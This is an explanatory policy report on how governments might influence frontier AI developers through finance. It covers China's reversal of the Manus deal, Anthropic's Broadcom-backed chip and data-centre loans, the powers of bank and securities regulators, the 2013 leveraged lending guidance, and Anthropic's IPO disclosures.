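The American rule depended on where Butterfly Effect was based, who owned it and how it used its models. A company can change its base and ownership, and an investor has to know all three facts before it buys. China instead considered where the technology and its makers came from, which no later move could change. Because China also had power over the founders, it could act four months after the deal closed.

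The United States can also reverse completed deals. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly, which had become part of TikTok by the time CFIUS reviewed the purchase years later. In August 2020 the government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, but ByteDance did not give up majority ownership until January 2026, after Congress had passed a special law and the Supreme Court had upheld it. Manus announced its independence less than four months after China's order, partly because China did not have to give reasons or defend the order in court.

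China's method would also be weaker against founders with no family or business in the country, or a buyer that earned nothing there.

Manus is also a poor guide to frontier training. It bought access to other companies' models and needed only a fraction of a frontier developer's computing equipment. Reversing the sale changed who owned a product and who employed its engineers, but probably did not noticeably change how much training Meta or any Chinese developer did. It did not leave Manus short of money either, since the October round alone raised more than six times what Benchmark's round had.

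A frontier developer would find it harder to move abroad than Manus did. Its engineers could leave, but it would have to leave its data centres behind and find a host country with enough chips and power to replace them. The home government would therefore have more assets within its reach.

### China's tighter controls and the response from investors

The American rules may have helped push Manus out of China. According to Morgan Lewis, pension funds and other institutions worried about their exposure to China put pressure on venture capital firms, and start-ups with Chinese origins must then restructure to get American money. Some contracts require key staff to leave China or the company to stop serving Chinese users. Others let investors demand that the company buy back their shares if regulators intervene. Manus took several of these steps soon after its American funding drew criticism,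 though the timing alone does not prove that Benchmark required them.

A Chinese team that moves abroad and joins an American company might seem a success for Washington, and Chinese officials had the opposite interest. State television said the order prohibited improper "washing" of a company's Chinese identity. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, denied that China was banning AI companies from going abroad. Founders may conclude otherwise. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said they would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

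China also moved against foreign investment at an earlier stage. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* recounts a Bloomberg report, published three days before the Manus order, that China was considering requiring leading technology companies to get government approval before accepting American investment. According to Withers, later reports of such a requirement named ByteDance and the AI developer Moonshot AI, among others. These accounts come from the press, not from a published rule, but if the requirement is in force, American investors face limits from both governments.

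Listing shares through an offshore company has also become harder. Many Chinese start-ups use a "red chip" structure, in which a parent in a place such as the Cayman Islands owns the Chinese business and sells shares in Hong Kong. This suits foreign venture capital funds, which can invest in the parent and later sell its shares. China's securities regulator confirmed in March 2026 that it had asked some companies to dismantle these structures before listing. Withers reports that only one red chip company was cleared to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 over a comparable period in 2025. Companies can still list there through a parent registered in mainland China, so the change affects who has authority over them more than their ability to raise money.

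Some start-ups have begun asking their investors whether to simplify their offshore structures. Manus considered a joint venture registered in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong listing, but it will not begin that process before 2027. Deal documents increasingly provide for several possible places to list. Law firms now advise investors to trace where a start-up's technology and engineers came from, and to consider asking the NDRC for clearance before closing. Many had previously seen little benefit in filing, because the worst likely outcome was an order to undo the deal.

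Morgan Lewis also warns that China's claim over Manus gives American regulators a reason to treat similar companies as Chinese even after they move. The current outbound rules do not depend on whether China claims authority over a company, so the order alone would not make a company subject to them. The Treasury's proposed definition, which is based on who can direct a company's management, would make it easier to argue that such companies are Chinese.

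Most of the evidence about investors' behaviour comes from law firms, which earn fees from the kind of advice they recommend. It shows that investors have more to check, but it doesn't show how much foreign investment China's AI companies have lost. Chinese investors, at least, were still willing to put more than $500 million into Manus less than six months after the order.

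## Anthropic's data centre debt: who could set conditions on lenders

Lenders can write conditions into a loan that bind the borrower for years, even though they rarely get a vote in the company, and a government that regulates the lenders might try to set some of those conditions. Anthropic is a good test case because outside lenders are paying for so much of its equipment. The debt behind its first building programme is nearly $50 billion, with $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide another $63 billion for chips, bringing the total to about $113 billion.

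### The $34.5 billion chip financing

The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, rather than Anthropic itself. It buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and principal, and the racks serve as collateral. *标杆“芯片融资”交易* (董, 2026) reports that Apollo, the investment firm that led the deal, also supplied $800 million of equity through its structured finance arm, which in effect owns the vehicle.

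The lenders pay out roughly $2.2 billion in each of about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Epoch AI explains that they release the money as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. The debt has three classes, which determine who gets paid first if money runs short.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
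|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. The A2 buyers included Athene, Apollo's insurance business, which looks for safe long-term debt to match what it owes its policyholders.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it must then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, $30 billion of it owed to the A1 and A2 lenders. If the racks sold for $20 billion, those lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

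Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* takes its figure for the most Broadcom could owe, $29 billion, from Broadcom's June quarterly report. This is slightly less than the $30 billion of protected debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last racks arrive. None of the companies' filings estimates the resale value of used TPUs, so outsiders cannot calculate Broadcom's likely loss. They also had to piece the deal together from several companies' reports, because Broadcom's note on the guarantee identifies Anthropic only as "a customer".

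### The five data centres

Five separate project companies borrowed the money for the data centres that will house Anthropic's machines. Each company leases its data centre to Fluidstack, a computing provider, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space.

| Project | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
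| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed about 60% more per megawatt than the other three. They may cost more to build, or their developers may be putting in less of their own money.

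At Lake Mariner, the lenders charge 7.75% interest. TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one opens, under a ten-year lease that can be extended for another ten. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete the work. Google also supports the rent at the other sites, on varying terms.

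### The banks' hesitation in October 2026

The $63 billion financing has much the same structure as the first, and deliveries are due to begin in 2027. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, worth about $43.5 billion, which Broadcom supports. Most of the rest is riskier debt without that support, and Blackstone has committed $9 billion of it, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (2026).

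Some of the banks considered pulling out in the final weeks because they thought the return was too low for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent a weekend negotiating with them and kept them in by accepting higher interest rates and promising stronger protection against losses. The banks had reason to be cautious, since many were still holding AI loans they had meant to sell. Morgan Stanley was struggling to find buyers for about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield.

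Lenders in this position can ask for more than they could a year earlier. They asked for higher returns and a stronger guarantee, but no report of the talks mentions limits on how Anthropic may use the chips. A regulator that wanted such limits would have to give lenders a reason to ask for them.

### Which regulator could reach each party

American law splits oversight of these lenders and suppliers among several regulators. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of banks.

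| Party | Main US regulator | What it can do now | Can it set conditions on how the computers are used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, such as Citigroup | Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC | Examine loans, require capital, cap lending to one borrower, stop unsafe practices | Only if the use affects repayment |
| Insurers, such as Athene | State insurance departments | Limit investments and require capital against them | Only if the use affects the insurer's solvency |
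| Private credit funds, such as Apollo's | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Require reports and fair treatment of the funds' clients | No |
| Suppliers giving backstops: Broadcom, Google | SEC for disclosure, Commerce Department for exports | Make them publish important guarantees; license chip exports | Not for chips in the United States |
| Borrowers and tenants: the special purpose vehicles, Fluidstack, Anthropic | SEC, when they sell securities | Require disclosure and punish fraud | No |

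Bank supervisors have the broadest powers. A national bank can generally lend a single borrower no more than 15% of its capital, plus another 10% for loans secured by readily marketable collateral, and supervisors can order any bank to stop a practice that endangers it. They could plausibly treat weak security at Anthropic as a credit risk, since a developer whose model weights were stolen might lose customers and stop paying rent. A requirement to give notice of training runs would be harder to justify on credit grounds, and a limit on training would be harder still, because the lenders expect revenue from better models to repay them.

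Supervisors would also face political resistance. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using reputational risk as a ground for criticising banks, and to act against banks that turn away customers for political reasons. A regulator that asked banks to judge a developer's safety practices would have to explain how its request differed from the practices the order targets.

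State regulators can most practically influence insurers through the capital they require them to hold against each investment. They set that requirement largely by credit rating, and the A1 and A2 notes have private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. If regulators distrusted those ratings and demanded more capital, Athene would want a higher interest rate or would buy less. Regulators would find it much harder to tell Athene which clauses to put in the contract. Iowa regulates Athene's main American insurer, but the group also has reinsurance companies in Bermuda, so a single state could not easily control where it holds such debt.

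The SEC has less power over private credit funds. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's stricter rules for private fund managers, holding that the agency had exceeded its authority. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, can place a large non-bank lender under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if it finds that the lender could threaten the country's financial stability.

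Broadcom and Google are the hardest parties for Anthropic to replace. Palladium observes that nearly all the outside money for AI infrastructure enters through deals whose credit ultimately depends on the same few companies. Broadcom backstops about $73 billion of senior debt in the two chip financings, so a condition on that backstop would cover far more of Anthropic's machines than a condition on any one lender. But a chip company does not need a financial regulator's approval to guarantee debt, and Broadcom has little reason to volunteer a limit on a customer whose growth increases its chip sales.

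Congress would probably have to pass a law to give any regulator that power. The Credit Control Act of 1969 created a similar one, allowing the president to authorise the Federal Reserve to regulate any type of credit, by any lender. President Carter used it in 1980, and the Act expired two years later.

### What a lending condition could require

Anthropic has already accepted tight restrictions on some borrowed money. Besides its backstops, Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to lend the company up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* calculates that the notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year chip lease. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports from the published contract that Anthropic can use the notes only to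 pay the quarterly rent and never receives the money as cash.

The contract also penalises breaches. Notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Interest compounds quarterly, so $10 billion of notes would cost Anthropic about $430 million more in the first year at the higher rate. KSL says that certain defaults could also make much of the remaining rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

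These terms exist to protect Broadcom's money. A government could use the same methods to write safety terms for the chip financing, for example:

- Before each release of money, an independent auditor confirms that Anthropic meets a named standard for protecting its model weights.
- Anthropic notifies a government office 30 days before it devotes more than half of the financed machines to one training run.
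- If Anthropic breaches either term, the lenders withhold the next release until the auditor confirms that it has corrected the problem.

Withholding a release would deny Anthropic access to about $2.2 billion of chips at a time, a serious but proportionate penalty. The lenders expect to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027, leaving $10.5 billion, and after the last stage they will have nothing to withhold. They could still declare a default over a missed audit, but that would endanger their own repayment. A higher interest rate is a more believable threat. An extra quarter of a percentage point on the full $34.5 billion would cost about $86 million a year.

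The terms would also have to appear in several contracts. The lenders' agreement binds AI XPV Platform, which does not train models, so the platform would need to put the same terms into its lease with Anthropic. For the data centres, both the project company's lease with Fluidstack and Fluidstack's contract with Anthropic would have to include them. If Broadcom or Google took over a lease after a default, the terms would have to bind that company too.

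Lenders can usually agree to waive a breach, and commercial lenders might well waive one that did not threaten their money. The government would therefore have to forbid them to waive the safety terms without its consent. It would also need to check the notices itself, because a bank or insurer has no staff who could judge whether a training run is dangerous.

### What the Equator Principles changed

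Banks already have shared lending conditions that deal with harm to people outside the deal. Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles in 2003 for large construction projects such as dams, mines and pipelines, and more than 100 financial institutions have since joined. Under these voluntary rules, a bank sorts each project by its environmental and social risk. For the riskiest projects, the borrower has to assess the likely harm, consult the people affected, and agree a plan to reduce it. An independent expert reviews this work, and the bank requires the borrower to follow the plan as a term of the loan.

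The Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project in Russia's far east is one of the better examples of lenders' influence. In 2005, while seeking international loans, the developer moved the route of its undersea pipelines away from the feeding grounds of endangered grey whales, after an independent panel of scientists had reviewed the plans. Public development banks and campaigners also pressed the company, so the Equator Principles were only partly responsible for the change.

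By contrast, seventeen banks, most of them signatories to the principles, financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline despite the objections of the Standing Rock Sioux, who feared for their water supply. After large protests, the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan in 2017. The pipeline began commercial service that June. The builder had already received the loan, so ING's sale only changed who held the debt.

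The pipeline also exposed a gap in the principles, which treated compliance with national law as largely sufficient in rich countries with developed legal systems. Banks applying a similar code to an American AI developer would have little to enforce unless American law already set a standard for securing or testing models. Banks could also leave the code after signing it. Bank of America and Citigroup, two of the three banks arranging the $63 billion deal, withdrew from the Equator Principles in 2024, along with JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

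Comparing projects financed by signatories with other projects would not show how much the principles achieve, because careful developers may be more willing to borrow from banks that have signed. The cases suggest that conditions work best before the lenders have paid out the money, and when the developer expects the next lender to set the same conditions.

### How Anthropic could avoid a lending condition

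If a condition applied only to banks, Anthropic could seek the same loan without that condition from an insurer or private credit fund. Some risky lending similarly moved to non-banks after American regulators issued guidance in 2013.

The money could also come from foreign lenders. American supervisors oversee the US branches of foreign banks but have much less influence over loans made from Tokyo or Abu Dhabi, and CFIUS does not normally review ordinary loans. The Basel Committee, the main international body for bank supervisors, could recommend a common approach, but its standards concern capital and risk management, and each country decides how to apply them. The US government would have more success attaching the condition to the borrower or to Broadcom's backstop, which would bind whoever supplied the money.

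Anthropic could also use its own cash. Mowshowitz reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and the $131 billion it held by October was nearly four times the first chip financing. It could have refused a condition on that deal and bought the racks itself. But its computing commitments are about $800 billion, so it could not do this indefinitely, and its need for lenders will grow if it carries out its plans. Refusing a condition would then mean paying higher interest, which would leave less of the same budget for computing.

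Even a condition that applied to every lender would be hard to limit to training. Apollo (2026) says the chip platform is for "frontier model training and inference", and inference means running a finished model for customers. The same rack can switch between the two from week to week. If a lender's condition restricted training on the financed chips, Anthropic could use them to serve customers and train on other machines, such as those it rents from Amazon or Microsoft. A lender that had the racks sold after a breach would stop the training run, but would also cut off customers such as hospitals, banks and software companies.

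A loan term that covered all of Anthropic would solve part of this problem. Lenders often require a borrower's entire group to meet a financial target, and they could also require Anthropic to report every training run above a set size, wherever it takes place. To check those reports, they would depend on Anthropic's own records or the cooperation of rival cloud companies. Security standards are easier to check, because an auditor can inspect a particular building and the access rules for its machines.

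### Warnings about AI debt

Central banks and international financial bodies worry about AI debt for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. A January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements put outstanding private credit to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion. These companies were paying about the same interest margins as other borrowers, although share prices implied that investors expected extraordinary growth from AI. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, who wrote the bulletin, concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk, or shareholders overestimating future profits.

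The same month, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England had warned in December 2025 that losses on AI lending could make such a fall more dangerous for the financial system.

In Anthropic's deals, Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees much of the debt that pays for them and has offered to lend Anthropic part of the rent. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Broadcom would lose a customer and owe money to the lenders, while any rent loans it had made to Anthropic might not be repaid. KSL reports that the credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk. The investment banker Robert Leitao called the arrangements "quite a concentrated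 bet right now on two companies".

The usual responses to this concern are better disclosure, stress tests and more capital at banks and insurers. These could slow some construction by making AI loans scarcer or more expensive. But a regulator would apply them most strictly to developers that might fail to repay, and those developers don't necessarily have the most dangerous models. Cape Fear Advisors note that Broadcom's filing describes Anthropic's use of the new capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". A model that could help build biological weapons might also earn its developer enough to repay its loans easily.

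Regulators can remove the financial danger without affecting the training. The banks in the October deal plan to sell about $21 billion of their loans as bonds, starting in early 2027. If investors buy the bonds, the banks could lose less, but Anthropic will still receive the same chips.

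## The 2013 leveraged lending guidance: what happened when regulators restrained banks

American regulators have already tried to make banks cut back on a kind of lending that other lenders were free to continue. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, or lending to companies that are deep in debt or will be once they borrow. Private equity firms often use such loans to buy companies. A bank typically arranges the loan and sells pieces of it to other banks, funds and insurers, which is called syndication.

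Economists have since measured how the banks, their borrowers and competing lenders responded. Their studies provide better evidence on substitution than we yet have from AI financing.

### What the regulators asked for

The regulators' main measure compared a company's debt with its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), a rough guide to the cash available to repay lenders. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), each bank wrote its own definition of a leveraged loan, but common signs of one were total debt above four times EBITDA or a plan to spend the money on a takeover. The regulators wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They also considered whether the borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or half its total debt, within five to seven years.

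Suppose an investment firm buys a chain of clinics with EBITDA of $100 million and gives it $700 million of debt, seven times its earnings. If interest, tax and investment leave $25 million a year for repayment, the chain will repay $175 million in seven years, a quarter of its debt. The regulators wanted to see half repaid in that time. A bank could still legally make this loan, but examiners would probably rate it poorly.

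Banks did not know how strictly examiners would apply all this. Mondaq's *Banks could remain cautiously optimistic after leverage guidance clarification* quotes Federal Reserve staff who called the guidance "complicated and potentially subject to different interpretations". In November 2014 the regulators answered 26 questions about it, which the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* reproduces. Some answers were mild. Six times EBITDA was not a fixed limit, for example, and a borrower that repaid more slowly would not automatically fail. Others left banks less room:

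- Making a loan that deserved a rating below "pass" from the first day was inconsistent with safe banking.
- A bank that arranged a loan counted as its originator even if it sold the whole loan to others.
- A bank could not leave a loan out of its definition merely because the money was not for a takeover.
- An American bank could not escape the guidance by recording the loan at a foreign office.

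### How far banks cut back

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the 2014 clarification. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

Calem, Correa and Lee (2017) measured the banks' response in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*. They used the supervisors' register of syndicated loans, with 56,712 observations of lenders from late 2009 to the third quarter of 2015. For each lender and quarter, they calculated the share of new term loans that went to borrowers rated below investment grade.

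The banks' share of risky loans did not fall after March 2013. It rose in the first quarter under the guidance, perhaps because of a surge in deals. In the year after the clarification, it was about 27 percentage points below its average since the financial crisis. Other versions of the calculation give falls of between 15 and 37 points. These are large falls relative to the banks' average share of 71% over the whole period.

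The estimate has weaknesses. It mostly compares banks with their own past. Calem and colleagues adjusted for bond yields, share price volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds, but oil prices also collapsed in late 2014, which hurt many indebted energy companies. Nonbanks are a poor comparison group because nearly all their syndicated loans already went to risky borrowers. The result is also a share of each bank's own lending, so it can't show the dollar value of the loans that disappeared or that other lenders replaced.

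The two studies disagree about which banks reacted. Calem and colleagues found similar falls at banks inside and outside the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and at American and foreign banks. The guidance covered foreign banks' American branches, which helps explain their response. The similar fall at banks outside the stress tests is harder to reconcile with an effect mainly on the largest banks. Both studies found that banks changed little for nearly 20 months, until regulators explained how they would judge individual loans.

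### Where the borrowers went

Nonbanks made 7.4% of leveraged loans by number before the guidance, according to Mondaq, and their share grew afterwards. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* (Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri, 2023) explains which borrowers moved to nonbanks, using S&P data on each loan's covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set level. The clarification made it harder for banks to offer loans without meaningful covenants. Companies could then choose between a cheaper bank loan with more covenants and a more expensive nonbank loan with fewer.

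Companies that minded covenants less stayed with the banks. Financially weaker ones went to nonbanks or left the leveraged loan market. Nonbanks therefore did not fully replace the banks, and the borrowers who lost access were those that lenders found least attractive.

*Impact of Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2022) reports mixed results for loans that the largest American banks arranged with nonbank partners between 2010 and 2015. Leveraged lending became less common and less risky, and nonbanks participated less in these bank-led loans. Some risky lending moved outside the banking system. But interest margins fell and covenants became weaker. The weaker covenants are hard to reconcile with the finding of Abuzov and colleagues that banks demanded more covenants, though the two studies used different loan data, which may explain the conflict.

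Some very large deals still went ahead. In March 2015, four months after the clarification, investors completed the purchase of the pet shop chain PetSmart for $8.7 billion, which was 9.1 times its EBITDA by some measures. The ratio of debt to EBITDA was lower, because the buyers paid part of the price with their own money.

Banks may also have financed the lenders that replaced them. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. Nonbanks did not appear to lend on laxer terms than banks. Regulators had anticipated such indirect lending, and in their 2014 answers to questions about the guidance, they told banks to measure and report loans to certain funds as leveraged loans if the funds held such loans. This let supervisors see the indirect lending but did not stop it.

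### How the guidance ended

The regulators took public comments in 2012 but issued the final document as guidance, which lacks the legal force of a regulation, and never sent it to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must submit each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn it by joint resolution. The regulators argued that their guidance was not a rule because it was not binding.

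Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act covered the guidance. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (October 2017), GAO agreed that the guidance was a non-binding statement of policy but concluded that the Act covers such statements too. American Banker reported in *GAO ruling puts leveraged lending guidance in GOP crosshairs* that the decision opened a 60-day window for Congress to repeal the guidance.

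Congress let the guidance stand, but in 2018 it used the same procedure to repeal a consumer regulator's five-year-old guidance on car loans. Such a repeal also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it.

In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee urged the regulators to withdraw the leveraged lending guidance. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), they complained that examiners had kept enforcing it after GAO's decision. The OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew it on 5 December and told banks to follow general principles of safe lending instead. The Federal Reserve did not join the announcement.

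The two agencies said the guidance had been too restrictive, had mistakenly covered loans to financially strong companies, and had pushed lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". The studies support the last point. They also found that banks made fewer risky loans, as regulators had wanted in 2013, but the agencies did not credit the guidance for this.

### Operation Choke Point and the fair banking order

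The leveraged lending guidance concerned whether borrowers could repay, but officials have also pressed banks over customers in lines of business that the officials distrusted. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, sending more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors to find those that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had already published a list of merchant types that it associated with high risk, which included both outright scams and lawful trades such as payday lending and the sale of firearms and ammunition.

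Some banks closed the accounts of lawful businesses. The Justice Department defended the operation as a campaign against fraud. Payday lenders and Republicans in Congress accused officials of strangling industries they had no power to ban. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

Kunal Sachdeva and three co-authors later found that the targeted banks cut their lending to the affected industries, but most of the firms borrowed from other banks on similar terms. Firms could replace their lenders more easily than after the leveraged lending guidance, because they only had to find a bank that officials had not targeted.

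President Trump's August 2025 order on fair access to banking cites Operation Choke Point as an abuse. It covers both refusals and worse terms when a bank's reasons are political, and it protects lawful businesses. The order required regulators to delete reputational risk, the danger that a customer will damage a bank's good name, from their guidance and manuals. Under the order, banks should instead base decisions on objective analysis of each customer's risk.

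### What a regulator could ask of banks that lend to AI developers

Training a large AI model is lawful, so if the OCC told banks to charge a developer more because its models might be dangerous, the developer could accuse the agency of repeating Operation Choke Point. The accusation might be unfair, since the order concerns political dislike, and fear that a model could help someone build a weapon is not obviously political. But officials who answer to the president would take a risk by relying on that distinction. A later president could revoke the order, though banks that remember being punished for refusing customers might still hesitate.

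Without a new law, regulators could more safely tell banks to examine what would happen if a developer's sales fell short, how quickly its chips would lose value, and how much they had already lent to projects that depend on the same few companies. Regulators would have to submit even informal guidance to Congress. The 2014 experience suggests they would also have to explain how examiners would rate particular loans, because general warnings had changed little.

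Delay would weaken the effect. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI thought possible in 2025, training compute would grow about fourteenfold in the nearly 20 months that passed between the guidance and its clarification.

Even the old guidance might not have covered Anthropic's chip debt. The 2014 answers let banks exclude certain loans secured on equipment or property if repayment did not rely on the value of the whole business. The racks of TPUs are equipment, and Broadcom's backstop gives most of the lenders another source of repayment. An examiner could have objected that the rent still depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

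Ordinary leveraged lending differs from AI financing in other ways, some of which would help a regulator. Most leveraged loans in 2013 were larger than $50 million, but they went to so many companies that regulators had to rely on each bank's own definition of a leveraged loan and on samples of its loans. The largest AI financings are few enough for officials to list by name, so a regulator would quickly notice if one of Anthropic's two chip deals moved from banks to a fund.

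The size of these loans also makes the banks harder to replace. A fund that could lend $700 million to a chain of clinics might be unable to take over the $43.5 billion of senior loans that three banks are arranging for Anthropic. Several funds would have to act together, and some would probably borrow from banks to do it. Regulators who wanted to restrain the lending would therefore also have to limit banks' loans to the funds, which they did not do in 2014.

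Private credit already supplies much of the money for AI, so developers would not have to wait for new lenders to enter the market. A leading developer also has little in common with the weak companies that dropped out of the market after 2014. Tighter bank supervision would probably raise Anthropic's interest costs and might delay a very large deal while its arrangers found other lenders. The borrowers most likely to lose their funding are smaller data centre builders with poor credit, and they do not decide which models their tenants train.

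## Anthropic's stock market listing: what securities disclosure reveals

On 26 October 2026, 24 days before its shares began trading, Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time. American securities law requires a company to disclose its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. Buyers decide whether the risks are worth taking, and the law gives the government no say over how a company trains its models, so disclosure mainly helps a government learn what developers plan.

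### What an unlisted company can keep private

Most unlisted American companies never have to publish accounts. When one raises money privately, it usually files a short form with the SEC naming its executives and the amount raised. A company with 2,000 or more shareholders of record must normally start reporting even without a public offering, but employees who received their shares as pay don't count, so a very large company can stay private for years.

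Before the filing, outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances mainly from its own announcements and from leaks. One of the best sources was the registration statement of a competitor, SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX disclosed a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026. A company that files confidentially must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SEC staff had the document for almost five months, and the public had it for just over three weeks before trading began.

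State law can reach unlisted developers more directly. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, whether or not they sell shares to the public.

### What a listed company must report

| Document | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before any shares are sold | Audited accounts, risk factors, management's discussion of finances, ownership, important contracts |
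| Quarterly and annual reports | 45 days after a quarter and 90 days after a year, for a newly listed company | Updated accounts, risks and discussion |
| Report of a major event (Form 8-K) | Usually four business days | Specified events, such as a major contract, a new chief executive or a material cyberattack |
| Insider's report (Form 4) | Two business days | Share dealings by directors and senior executives |

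Risk factors are the dangers that could make the shares a bad investment. In the discussion of finances, managers have to explain why results changed and describe any known trend likely to affect future results. Companies also attach important contracts, though they can black out terms that are immaterial and commercially sensitive. One of these attachments revealed the penalty interest rate on Anthropic's Broadcom notes.

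The list of major events does not include the start of a large training run. A theft of model weights would probably count as a material cyberattack, but the four-day deadline runs from when the company decides the theft is material, and the attorney general can delay publication on national security grounds. Share dealings are disclosed more quickly. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026) shows that on 27 November Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, bought 830,000 shares for $1.299 each under an option and sold them for about $75 million.

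SEC staff can ask a company to correct or add to its registration statement, but they do not certify it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has approved the shares or checked that the prospectus is accurate.

Lawsuits are the main check on accuracy. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something the rules require, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares, known as underwriters, can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later reports, investors must sue under a general anti-fraud rule and prove intent or recklessness. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can use that rule to sue over an omission only if it makes a statement misleading.

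Promises to take safety seriously are usually too general to support a lawsuit, but specific claims can be expensive. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors it had a strong safety record. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders sued, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. Courts have also let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened. This gives a listed AI developer a reason to be candid about accidents it knows of, although the money goes to shareholders rather than to the people an accident harms.

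### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic updated its filing on 2 November with third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Without a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

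Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, but its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion. Most of the difference arose because Anthropic's value rose, which increased the liabilities it had to record on notes that convert into shares. The company had $131 billion on hand, but a regulator who looked only at the net loss might think it was close to running out of money.

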